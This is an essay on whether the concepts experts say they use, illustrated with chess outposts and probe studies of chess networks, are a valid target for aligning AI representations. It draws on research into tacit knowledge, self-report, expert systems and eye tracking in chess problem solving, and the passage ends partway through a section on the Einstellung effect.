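# Are experts' stated concepts a sound target for aligning AI representations?

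## From an expert's words to a test of an AI model

One way to test whether an AI system handles a task as people do is to start from the concepts that human experts name. Researchers collect the words skilled people use to explain their judgments, search for matching patterns inside a neural network, and treat a match as a sign that the network handles the task somewhat as the experts do. This method assumes that experts' words describe how they judge. Psychologists have argued for decades over how far people can report their own thought processes, and in the 1970s the same difficulty slowed engineers who tried to turn experts' advice into computer programs.

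The method is easy to follow in chess because players have an unusually exact vocabulary. An outpost is a square, on the fourth to seventh row counted from a player's own side, that one of the player's pawns protects and no enemy pawn can attack. Knights benefit most from outposts because they have a short reach and are most effective close to the enemy position. In a 2001 game between the grandmasters Viswanathan Anand and Vassily Ivanchuk, Anand's white knight had an outpost on c4. Ivanchuk had no pawn on the neighbouring d-file, and his b-pawn had advanced too far to threaten the knight, since pawns never move backwards. If a student asked a chess master why this knight is strong, the master might answer that it stands on an outpost.

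That answer contains a stated concept, which is a feature or principle that an expert names when explaining a judgment. A cue in use is information that changes the expert's judgment, whether or not the expert can name it. An experimenter could check whether the outpost is a cue in use by shifting one black pawn so that it can chase the knight away, changing the rest of the position as little as possible, and asking the master again. If the master's opinion of the knight stays the same across many such pairs of positions, the outpost was not what made the knight look strong.

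To test a chess network for a concept such as "knight outpost", researchers first need examples. Annotators mark each position in a collection as containing a knight outpost or not, and each mark is a concept label. The researchers then feed the positions to the network, which computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, to get from the board to a move. The pattern of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the position. (Neuroscientists use the word in the same way for a pattern of activity in a brain.) Next, the researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from those numbers alone, and test it on positions not used in training. If it is right much more often than chance, the numbers contain information that separates positions labeled as having an outpost from the rest. The labels are the alignment target here, meaning the human data that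 researchers compare with a model's representations or train the model to match. Other data could also serve as the target, such as the moves that strong players chose.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on six concepts, including knight outposts, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They summarized one result as "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens," but they had measured the accuracy of probes.

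### The argument in four steps

Getting from the accuracy of a probe to a statement about thinking takes an argument, which researchers seldom write out. It goes like this:

1. The stated concept names a cue in use. When masters say "outpost", outposts really do sway their judgment.
2. The concept labels capture what the expert means by the word.
3. A successful probe shows that the model has the concept.
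4. So the model's thinking resembles the expert's.

Psychologists have used several methods to study whether outposts influence the master. Some record what players say while solving a problem (a concurrent report) or afterwards about how they solved it (a retrospective report), and compare the reports with the players' eye movements and results. Others ask skilled people to describe a skill that researchers can measure independently in a laboratory. A third group asks people how much weight they give each cue and compares their answers with the weights that best predict their choices.

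The labels have a different problem, one that philosophers knew about long before probes existed. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) retells W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and no amount of pointing can settle which. Similarly, a set of chess positions labelled "outpost" may fit "a knight that no pawn can chase", "a knight deep in enemy territory" and "a well-placed knight" about equally well. Annotators can avoid this ambiguity by applying the textbook definition strictly, but then they lose part of what a master has in mind. The definition doesn't include the fact that an outpost is worth more near the centre than at the edge of the board, or more when the opponent has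 no convenient piece to trade for the knight. Testing this premise therefore involves checking how the annotators chose and marked their positions. Researchers can also compare two models of human judgment, one built from criteria that people have put into words and one trained directly on the judgments. The amount by which the second predicts better is called the articulability gap, and a large gap suggests that the words, or the labels made from them, have lost something.

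A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it or that the information is about outposts at all. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A chess probe could go wrong in the same way if, say, the positions with outposts happened to contain fewer pawns than the others. They also warn that correspondences between representations "do not guarantee" that a model uses human concepts in a human-like way. Probing experiments on chess networks partly test whether a model does so, especially when they use positions unlike the training examples. A more demanding test would be to alter the activity that the probe reads and check whether the network picks a different move.

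Even if all of this goes well, the conclusion needs further support, because two chess players can share a concept and think quite differently. One may give an outpost heavy weight early on, while the other considers it only to break a tie between moves. "The expert's thinking" is also hard to pin down as a standard. Slatter, in *Cognitive emulation in expert system design*, a review from the era of rule-based AI, observed that specialists in the same field can be expected to reason in idiosyncratic ways, and that their thought processes can't be meaningfully averaged. The natural evidence would come from comparing models with what experts do rather than what they say.

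The argument is just as weak when the probe fails. If chess masters talk about outposts but judge knights by something else, a network with no trace of outposts in its late layers might be closer to the masters than one that encodes them perfectly. A failed probe is evidence that the network evaluates knights differently from humans only if humans use outposts to judge them.

### How a stated concept can misdescribe a judgment

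The master's answer about the knight could be wrong in more than one way, each with different consequences for using it as an alignment target.

The master's explanation could leave cues out. Perhaps the master would have valued the knight much less if Black could have traded a bishop for it, but didn't mention this. The stated concept is then correct but incomplete, and researchers can fix the target by adding the missing concepts if someone can name them. If nobody can, the missing part is tacit knowledge, which guides skilled performance but which its holder cannot fully put into words.

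An expert's explanation could give a cue the wrong weight. A cue's weight is how strongly it counts in a judgment, and we can either ask the person for it or infer it from their choices. A chess master might call an outpost decisive, while their choices over a few hundred positions show that outposts shift their verdict only slightly and that king safety mostly determines it. It would still be reasonable to look for outposts inside a network, but not to rank networks by how prominently they encode them.

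The answer could also name a cue that played no part in the judgment. The master may have recognised a position from an old game, or calculated a few moves ahead and liked the result, and said "outpost" afterwards because that is how chess books explain strong knights. This is a post hoc explanation, a reason constructed after a judgment, which need not have contributed to it. The explanation may still be correct, by luck or because the theory behind it is good. Training a network to match such a concept could push it away from the expert's way of judging.

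Probe accuracy would be the same whether the outpost was the master's whole reason or an afterthought, because it is calculated from the labels and the network's activity, not from how the master judged the knight.

### A description of thinking or a shared vocabulary

So far the stated concept has served as a description of how an expert judges, which can be true or false. It can also serve as a shared vocabulary. When a coach tells a pupil to find an outpost for the knight, the advice is good if the pupil's knights end up on better squares, regardless of how the coach thinks during a game. Similarly, a person checking a chess program's move may want it explained in terms of outposts because both the person and the program can apply that word to the board.

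Rane and colleagues set the field a goal that is mostly practical in this sense. They want people to be able to communicate with AI systems in ordinary language as well as they communicate with one another. In their example, the word "apple" makes one person think of a sweet red one and another of a tart green one, but the two still understand each other because their concepts are close enough. They also insist that using the same words is not enough. A physicist in Aristotle's tradition and one in Newton's could both talk about "motion" and misunderstand each other, because the first would mean changes of quality and the second the mechanics of projectiles.

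A vocabulary can therefore be useful even if experts don't think in its terms, but two conditions must hold. People and the machine must apply each word to the same cases. And if the program gives "outpost" as the reason for its move, the outpost must have affected the move, or the person checking it learns nothing about the program. We don't need to know whether outposts also drive the master's judgment.

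### Polanyi and the expert systems

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of the doubt about experts' words in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Four years later he reworded this as the better-known line that we can know more than we can tell. His first example was the cyclist, who keeps her balance by coordinating a complex pattern of muscular acts and may have no idea how she does it. He added that she may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it" and still go on cycling. These are two of the ways in which the chess master could be mistaken.

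Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. If she shifts her attention to the parts, she performs worse, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Polanyi thought that recognizing faces and diagnosing disease had the same structure, and he cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary as support. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but they picked out the wrong syllables when questioned.

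Polanyi thought some of this knowledge could be uncovered. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts, and that awareness of the parts ranges from fully conscious to inaccessible. Chess may also differ from cycling in important ways, since chess masters and physicians learn much of their craft through explicit argument, while cyclists rarely give reasons for each correction of the handlebars. His essay makes it plausible that the master's account is incomplete, but it doesn't establish how much is missing.

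In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that solved specialist problems by applying rules, most of which came from human experts. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes how his Stanford group worked. For PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease, engineers went through 100 carefully chosen cases with a lung physiologist and drew out 55 rules of the form "if these measurements, then this conclusion". No medical textbook contained them. As the rules accumulated, the engineers ran more cases, and the expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from what he had said. The finished program agreed with the expert in roughly 90 to 100 percent of 150 new cases, depending on the disease and how strictly agreement was defined.

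Feigenbaum reached a conclusion close to Polanyi's. He wrote that much of an expert's knowledge is private because the expert is unable to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." He called acquiring this knowledge the bottleneck in building useful programs. But he also believed that a patient second party could uncover it by working through many specific problems, and PUFF's builders had needed less than 50 hours with their expert. The agreement on fresh cases supports him as far as results go. It is little evidence of whether the physiologist had been applying those 55 rules all along, since engineers had adjusted them until the answers came out right.

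An editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, called the bottleneck a "slogan". The same issue carried a dissent from industry, D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*. It drew on some 2,000 collections of rules built by a software firm and its customers, and reported that experts who volunteer and are prompted in the middle of a real problem produce enough know-how to exhaust the engineer questioning them. D'Agapeyeff conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and the firm sold the tools. D'Agapeyeff was also wary of experts' unprompted explanations, writing that published accounts of how people reach decisions can be "mere post hoc rationalizations" and that experts seldom mention the many rules by which they check a first answer. Those rules come out when the program makes a mistake, and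 the expert may then name a factor the engineer has never heard of. General practitioners seemed to jump to a diagnosis using very few rules and check it afterwards, and D'Agapeyeff suspected that most experts do the same but are at first reluctant to admit it.

Builders of these systems also disagreed about whether a program should copy the expert's thinking, an approach Slatter called cognitive emulation. He pointed out that most of the famous programs had made little or no explicit attempt at it. One argument he listed in its favour was the hope that users would accept a system whose reasoning they could follow. The argument against it was that people have limited memory and trouble with probability, and a faithful copy would inherit both weaknesses. Some engineers tried to make a system's reasoning understandable without copying the expert's thinking. They stored the expert's rules in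 whatever form ran fastest and translated them back into the expert's terms only for users, without claiming that those terms described the processing. Slatter rejected both copying the expert's thinking in full and disregarding it entirely.

Engineers could also avoid relying on an expert's explanations by asking for examples and letting a program work out the rules. Slatter cites a study of soybean diseases by Michalski and Chilausky in which rules induced by a program made better diagnoses than rules taken from an expert. The comparison was of accuracy, and more accurate rules may be less like the expert's own. Induced rules also tended to be unreadable, a problem Shapiro tried to solve in a thesis on chess endgames. Chess experts supplied the examples, and a program induced the rules. By breaking the problem into parts, Shapiro obtained rules that people could understand and that correctly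 classified endgames that players of international master standard would find difficult.

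## What theories of self-report and expertise predict

The builders of expert systems could stop once a program's answers agreed with the expert's. Psychologists had the harder problem of determining whether someone who gives a reason for a judgment can know what caused it. Two papers in *Psychological Review*, from 1977 and 1980, set out the positions that researchers still argue from.

### Explaining yourself as a stranger would

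In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and what judgment they have reached, but may have little or no direct access to the process by which something influenced that judgment. When asked why they judged as they did, people may not search their memory of judging. They may instead use theories shared by most people around them to work out what would plausibly cause such a judgment, and report that. The report is often correct because the shared theories are often correct. But an observer who had only heard a description of the situation would give much the same report, and would be right or wrong on the same occasions. Nisbett and Wilson quoted Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell, and added that we also sometimes give explanations we have no way of knowing to be true.

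Their best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. A larger study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also showed a preference for the item on the right.

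A shopper who preferred one pair of stockings for its knit was wrong about the stockings, since every pair had the same knit, but it is harder to say whether she was wrong about her own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people had brought along their habit of shopping around and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. If the last pair then looked better made to her, she could truthfully report that as one step in her decision without knowing why it looked that way. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, objects more generally that researchers find influences such as position by comparing group averages and then ascribe them to individuals' reasoning. Even with no position effect, about one shopper in four would have picked the right-hand pair, and nobody can tell which shoppers those were. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the influence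 of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the 1977 review was selective and that its data did not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints from which participants guess what an experimenter expects.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, disputes that the stocking case tells us anything about introspection. It argues that the sceptics expect people to introspect the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper target is the process of deciding. It also argues that they confuse introspection with other mechanisms, such as reasoning about oneself or looking back on what one did. This may defend introspection, but it does little to support stated concepts. A master who calls a knight strong because it stands on an outpost is making a claim about a cause,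 and the article says causes are not the proper target of introspection.

A better test of the theory is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which the 1977 paper also describes. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers made four judgments of the applicant and estimated how much each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such factors would influence them. Nisbett and Wilson give these correlations:

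| Judgment | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers knew what had shaped their opinion of the applicant's intelligence. Observers' guesses also correlated .98 with the actual effects, since it is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. For the other three judgments, readers and observers agreed with each other and were both wrong. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The figures are rough because they compare group averages for only five factors. Agreement between the two groups also doesn't prove that both were guessing. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red may remember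 seeing it change, even though any bystander would give the same reason.

### Reading out short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied with a model of how people produce reports. Whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four. People can put its contents into words directly. Some of the contents pass into long-term memory, and people can retrieve them later, with gaps and mix-ups. People cannot report anything that never entered short-term memory, and if pressed to, they will infer an answer.

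For example, an adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory in a single step and has no intermediate result to report. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she briefly holds a carried 3, then 315, then the 45 she has to shift one place and add, and she can report each of them. On this view, whether people have access to a mental process depends on whether it leaves intermediate results in short-term memory, so the question has no single answer for all mental processes.

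Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation by how much work a person does between attending to something and saying it. At Level 1, people say aloud what they already have in mind as words or numbers, such as the number 315. One subject was no slower at mental multiplication when he spoke every step than when he worked in silence.

At Level 2, the speaker must first translate something, such as a picture, into words. A chess player does this when she pictures a knight's route and says "knight to d5." An experiment by Karpf required the same kind of translation. People looked at pairs of letters that differed in form, size, colour and other features, and had to discover which feature mattered. Those who thought aloud solved as many problems as those who kept quiet, but took about 50 percent longer.

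Level 3 covers reports that require selecting, inferring or explaining. For example, drivers asked to call out every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. People solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, found shorter solutions when they had to state a reason for each move, and the benefit remained in a follow-up experiment where they gave the reasons silently. Having to find reasons had changed how they solved the puzzle. An unpublished study of clinical psychologists is closer to the chess master's case. The psychologists judged two series of patient profiles, and some had to explain their judgments during the second. Those who explained took two to three times as long. A formula for how a psychologist weighed the cues in one series also applied less well to the other if the psychologist had to explain, which suggests that explaining changed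 the weights.

The same chess term can occur at different levels. A player who mutters "outpost on d5" while looking at the board may only be naming what she is attending to. If an interviewer later asks her why the knight is good and she says "because it has an outpost", she is explaining. An annotator who collects the word from both sources would treat the two uses as the same evidence.

Ericsson and Simon thought they could accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 findings and reject the conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson had often asked people to speculate, for example by asking why they supposed they had taken more electric shock than average. Some questions were about things no participant could remember, such as how they would have reacted under other conditions, and many were asked too late. The stocking question has a similar fault, because each shopper chose only once, from one arrangement,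 and could not remember choosing from another.

Ericsson and Simon also reread an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds the person had tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson stressed that the people who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped. Ericsson and Simon stressed that the people who forgot the hint had found the solution in a single step, while everyone who described several steps remembered it. Both findings fit Ericsson and Simon's model if people who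 had no trace of the hint made up a plausible cause. By then the two sides were close, agreeing that people know their focus of attention and the intermediate results of their thinking, and that they often guess at the rest.

### What practice removes from view

Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that experts should be worse than beginners at reporting their own thinking. As people practise a task, they carry out its steps without passing the intermediate results through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate stages. Recognising a familiar pattern takes perhaps a tenth of a second or less and leaves only the outcome to report.

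Simon and William Chase had applied this idea to chess in 1973. Their chunking theory holds that players store thousands of small, familiar arrangements of pieces, called chunks, and that recognising a chunk brings a promising move to mind. The player then checks a few such moves by calculating ahead. Template theory, which Simon developed with Fernand Gobet, adds that when strong players meet a chunk often, it grows into a template, a larger structure into which they can fit the details of a new position in about a quarter of a second. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intuition in chess* that recognition brings strategic ideas and tactical motifs to mind along with moves. A master who thinks of "outpost" together with the move can therefore truthfully report the thought, but the arrangement of pieces may have prompted both, with the word contributing nothing to the move.

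The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further in 1986. In their five-stage account of skill, learners rely on rules and separate features, while experts rarely deliberate over ordinary tasks and grasp a situation as a whole, without ever picking out its components. If the brothers are right, an expert who names a component is describing how a learner would do the task.

Chassy and colleagues tested a prediction on which template theory and the Dreyfus account differ. In template theory, players build up their grasp of a position from chunks, so with more pieces they should need more time and be less accurate after a short look. In the Dreyfus account, players see the whole position at once, so the number of pieces shouldn't matter. The researchers showed 63 players 56 positions for five seconds each. The players ranged from candidate masters to eight players rated above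 2700, a level that only 39 people in the world had reached at the time. They rated each position on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers measured error as the distance between each rating and that of a strong chess program. Skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in error, a large share for so brief a look. Players were also more accurate on the simpler positions, which had about 16 pieces, than on the complex ones, which had about 25.

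This favours template theory, which Gobet, one of the researchers, had helped to create. The evidence isn't decisive, because the complex positions also offered more possible moves, about 40 compared with 29, and might be harder to judge by any method. The researchers also didn't ask the players for reasons. If experts do assemble their judgments from parts, researchers could look for those parts, but they would be arrangements of particular pieces and might not match a word in a chess book.

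Masters' impression that they see a position whole isn't enough to show that they do. *Introspection* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes what the psychologist Alison Gopnik called an "illusion of expertise", in which an expert player seems simply to see how strong a move is and doesn't notice the theorising behind that impression.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge according to what keeps it tacit. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for social reasons, as when a master guards an opening idea or doesn't realise that a pupil needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the human body and brain. Polanyi's cyclist can't balance by following a formula, though a scientist may be able to write one down. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by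 taking part in it. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on local conventions about who gives way. D'Agapeyeff's experts produced some rules only after a program had made a mistake. Those rules look relational, and patient interviewing can recover knowledge of that sort. Chunks look somatic, so interviewing wouldn't reveal them, but a researcher could still infer them from a master's performance.

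### Doubts about unconscious knowledge

The researchers cited so far assume that people use a good deal of knowledge they cannot report. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether experiments support this. One area they reviewed was multiple-cue judgment, in which people predict an outcome from several cues, much as a physician diagnoses from symptoms. In a commentary on their review, *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann summarizes their argument that more reliable and valid measures of awareness reveal more awareness of influences researchers had supposed unconscious. Researchers conclude that people are unaware of an influence when they fail to detect awareness, which can easily happen if their questions are vague.

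Ericsson and Simon had already noticed one way this happens. Participants in learning experiments often fail to state the experimenter's rule because they are following a different rule that gives mostly the same answers. When researchers ask participants for their own rules at the right moment, those rules can match their behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people announced a rule before placing each card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Likewise, a chess master who fails to give an annotator's definition of an outpost may have a concept of her own that she can report.

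Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argued that researchers on implicit learning and subliminal perception had drawn mistaken conclusions by selecting people who scored low on noisy tests of awareness. Suppose a hundred people learn to sort chess positions and then take a short quiz about the rule. The quiz is noisy, so some people who know the rule score at chance through bad luck. A researcher who picks out the low scorers afterwards, and finds that they sorted well, will seem to have discovered unconscious knowledge. But these people's scores would tend to rise towards the average on another quiz.

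Unconscious influence may be weak where it does appear. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* reports an experiment in which people made decisions about masked stimuli that they were not aware of. They were right 58 percent of the time when the decision was simple and 54 percent when they had to combine the stimulus with something they could see. When they also had to draw a logical inference, they did not reliably do better than chance.

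We learn little about a chess master from masking experiments, because she can see every piece on the board. She may be unsure how much a visible feature swayed her, as the stocking shoppers were, and experiments on multiple-cue judgment are more relevant to that. People also get far less practice in laboratory tasks than a master has had, and long practice is the reason to expect that she finds moves without steps she can report. The criticism therefore doesn't refute chunking theory. But it does mean that a master's failure to explain a move is poor evidence of tacit knowledge until someone has questioned her well.

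### Which reports should be accurate

On Ericsson and Simon's model, the quality of a report depends mostly on the task. A chess player calculating a sequence of moves holds each move in short-term memory, so she should be able to report the sequence well. She should have little to say about why the first move occurred to her. A master should give a fuller report on a hard or unfamiliar position than on an easy one, because the hard one forces her to calculate. On the Dreyfus brothers' account, however, a list of components should misdescribe an expert's ordinary judgments no matter how carefully the researcher obtains it.

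Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people will correctly report what caused their judgments when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and when few other plausible causes are present that had no effect. They expected professionals to do fairly well if they are trained in which cues should count and get feedback. They cited clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose stated cue weights matched their judgments at least partly. But they attributed this to the professionals' memory of what they had been taught. To check, they suggested asking experts for their weights before they judge any cases, or asking what weights an average colleague would use. If those answers predict an expert's judgments as well as the weights the expert reports afterward, the later report has added nothing. Chess teaching supplies many plausible reasons for a move, and several apply in most positions. Nisbett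 and Wilson's account therefore implies that a master will often name a reason that had no effect.

Both sides expect reports to get worse with delay. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that later explanations would also become more stereotyped, as people forget what was in front of them and fall back on theory. They disagree with Ericsson and Simon about immediate reports. In most of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, they questioned people within minutes or seconds, and the answers were still wrong. But they granted that they had not shown that people could never report accurately, and that showing this would require interrupting a process while it was going on. Concurrent reports come close to this, and researchers can check them against eye movements. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, notes that people can report where their attention went during a visual search, but that it is still unclear whether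 this ability is continuous with the self-knowledge social psychologists study. So a chess master could accurately report which squares she looked at and still be wrong about why she liked the knight.

The wording of the question should matter too. Ericsson and Simon ranked questions by how easily someone could answer them without remembering anything. If a researcher asks "Did you use the outpost?", a yes is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the player mentions the outpost in answer to "What did you consider?", and strongest if she brings it up unprompted while thinking aloud. Newell and Shanks's criticism instead favors specific questions, since an open question can miss knowledge that a more specific one would bring out. A researcher can address both concerns by asking specific questions that don't give the answer away. For example, a master can look at pairs of positions that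 differ in one pawn and say which knight she prefers and why. The researcher can then check her reasons against her choices.

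## What players say while solving, checked against eye movements and results

Psychologists had records of chess masters thinking aloud decades before Ericsson and Simon explained when to trust such records. Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam who also played international chess, showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as if in a tournament while saying everything they were thinking, including plans and calculations. Nineteen players worked on one of the positions. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

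De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the English edition of his dissertation, recalls that he started with only a few general expectations, including that masters would choose better moves and calculate deeper. He found that they chose better moves but did not calculate deeper. He could hardly have learned the latter without having the players speak, because a player's final move doesn't show how far she calculated. The result went against what he had assumed as a strong player himself, which is some reason to think the players weren't just repeating a common belief about masters.

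De Groot describes a similar, earlier case, in which the French psychologist Alfred Binet sent 14 questions to masters who could play without seeing the board. This was in the 1890s, when psychologists generally believed that such players relied on a vivid visual memory, and Binet at first assumed the same. Nearly all the masters replied that they saw no details of colour or form. One wrote, "We know only that it is a Knight or a Pawn," and Binet changed his theory. Binet had no independent way to check these answers. Another player sketched his mental image, and de Groot remarked that nobody could show that the sketch resembled it.

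### Where the good moves come from

De Groot divided the choice of a move into four phases, which the Chess Programming Wiki summarizes. The player first grasps the position and forms general ideas, then tries out some concrete lines. She next examines one or two favourites in depth, and finally rechecks the argument. According to the wiki, players spend most of the arguing convincing themselves that one of two lines is better. If a master mentions an outpost at this stage, it may help her choose between the last two moves. But she has already discarded nearly all of the legal moves by then, many without mentioning them.

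Chassy and colleagues report that de Groot's players searched very selectively at every level of skill and that the best of them quickly turned to the good moves. Masters were better than weaker players mainly at this, but they did not describe how they did it. De Groot's players spent an average of 3.1 minutes getting their bearings before they considered particular moves. A player can say a good deal about a position in that time and then name a move, without the transcript showing how she got from one to the other.

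He looked for the answer in perception. He showed players a position briefly and asked them to reproduce it, which masters did remarkably well. Chase and Simon later found that this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. These results are the evidence behind chunking theory, although researchers have since found that experts keep a very small advantage even with random positions. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) reviews later experiments that also link expertise to perception. In one of them, players saw a king and two pieces that might be attacking it, and had to respond only to the piece the experimenters had marked. Experts tried to ignore the other piece but could not, and it interfered with their answers when it gave check and the marked piece did not.

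Reingold and Sheridan's own experiment separates a concept that players can state from what makes them quick to apply it. In the experiment, 18 experts and 24 novices searched six miniature boards for the one with a double check, in which two pieces attack the king at once. The experts were much faster than the novices when the boards showed the usual chess symbols, but they lost much of that lead when letters stood for the pieces. The definition of a double check is the same in both notations, so an expert who explained her answer by quoting it would be right about why the answer was correct but would leave out the familiar shapes that helped her find it so fast. However, finding a double check is much simpler than judging a position, and we can't tell from this experiment how much the look of the pieces matters when players judge one.

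### Looking for a shorter mate

Transcripts can be incomplete without being wrong. To check whether players' statements are true, researchers need a second record of the same thinking, and they obtained one in a series of chess experiments on the Einstellung effect. *Einstellung* is German for a mental set, and the effect is that a familiar idea prevents someone from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by training people to measure out water with a fixed sequence of pourings between jugs. He then gave them a problem that the sequence could not solve but a simpler method could, and 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of a group without the training.

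Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, adapted this for chess. They asked 34 strong players to think aloud while looking for the shortest win in a position with two forced checkmates. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a pattern young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then mates with a knight. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

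All 34 players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how many players at each level would find the shorter mate.

| Level | Found the three-move mate | Experts' guess |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not asked |
| International master | 50% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 59% |

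The players who failed were able to find the three-move mate, because all of them found it when the researchers moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. The experts' guesses of how many players would find it in the original position were far too high, and one expert insisted that no master would miss it. This matters for Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their own thinking with ideas an observer would share. Here the observers were strong players who had the solution in front of them, and they were badly wrong about how players like them think.

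The spoken reports did not explain why the players had missed the shorter mate. To find out, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), a second study by the same three researchers, tracked the eyes of candidate masters. A magazine article that reuses the title (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that all five players who saw the board with both mates missed the short one. They said they had looked for it after spotting the smothered mate, but during that search their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces of the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares needed for the short one. Another group, which saw only the board with the bishop moved, at first looked about equally at squares that mattered for the solution and squares that did not. Their eyes settled on the important squares shortly before they announced the mate.

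*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a 2010 summary by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, explains this as a feedback loop. Recognising a familiar pattern directs a player's attention to whatever fits it, and what she then notices makes her more confident that she has the right idea. The effect also persists after the pattern is gone. Experts who had first struggled with the two-mate board took 78 seconds to solve the board with the bishop moved, compared with 37 seconds for experts of similar strength who had not seen the first board.

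### What the players got wrong

"I am looking for a shorter mate" describes a goal, and a player can have that goal while her eyes stay on the wrong squares, so the eye movements don't show that the players' reports were false. The think-aloud experiment gives good reason to believe that the players did have this goal. The instructions were to find the shortest win. The grandmasters all looked for a shorter mate too, and found it after a median of seven seconds. Players who failed kept looking for eight or nine seconds before they settled for the smothered mate, about as long as the international masters and masters who succeeded. If they had failed because they weren't really trying, we would expect their searches to be shorter.

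The players seem to have been wrong about how well their attention followed the goal. When Bilalić and McLeod told the five players that the quick mate had been available on the first board, they were shocked, and one said it must have been a different problem: "I would have noticed such a simple solution." His claim about his own attention was false. He may have been reasoning from what he thought a player of his strength would see, much as the 12 experts probably did when they guessed how others would fare.

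Eye movements are not a perfect record of attention either. Both mates begin with the same queen check and end with the black king in the same corner, so a player searching for the shorter one had reason to look at some of the same squares as in the familiar one. Reingold and Sheridan also report in their review that experts take in more of a normal position at each glance than novices do and often look between pieces, so a player can consider a square without looking directly at it. The gaze data are convincing mainly because they agree with the results. Players whose eyes stayed on the familiar mate didn't find the shorter one, and players who found it looked at its squares just beforehand.

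Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, dealt with the overlap by putting the best move in a different part of the board. They tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players on four problems, mixed in with eight others. Each of the four seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner, but a black defender prevented it. The move associated with this mate was still good, though not the best, in one problem and a blunder in the other three.

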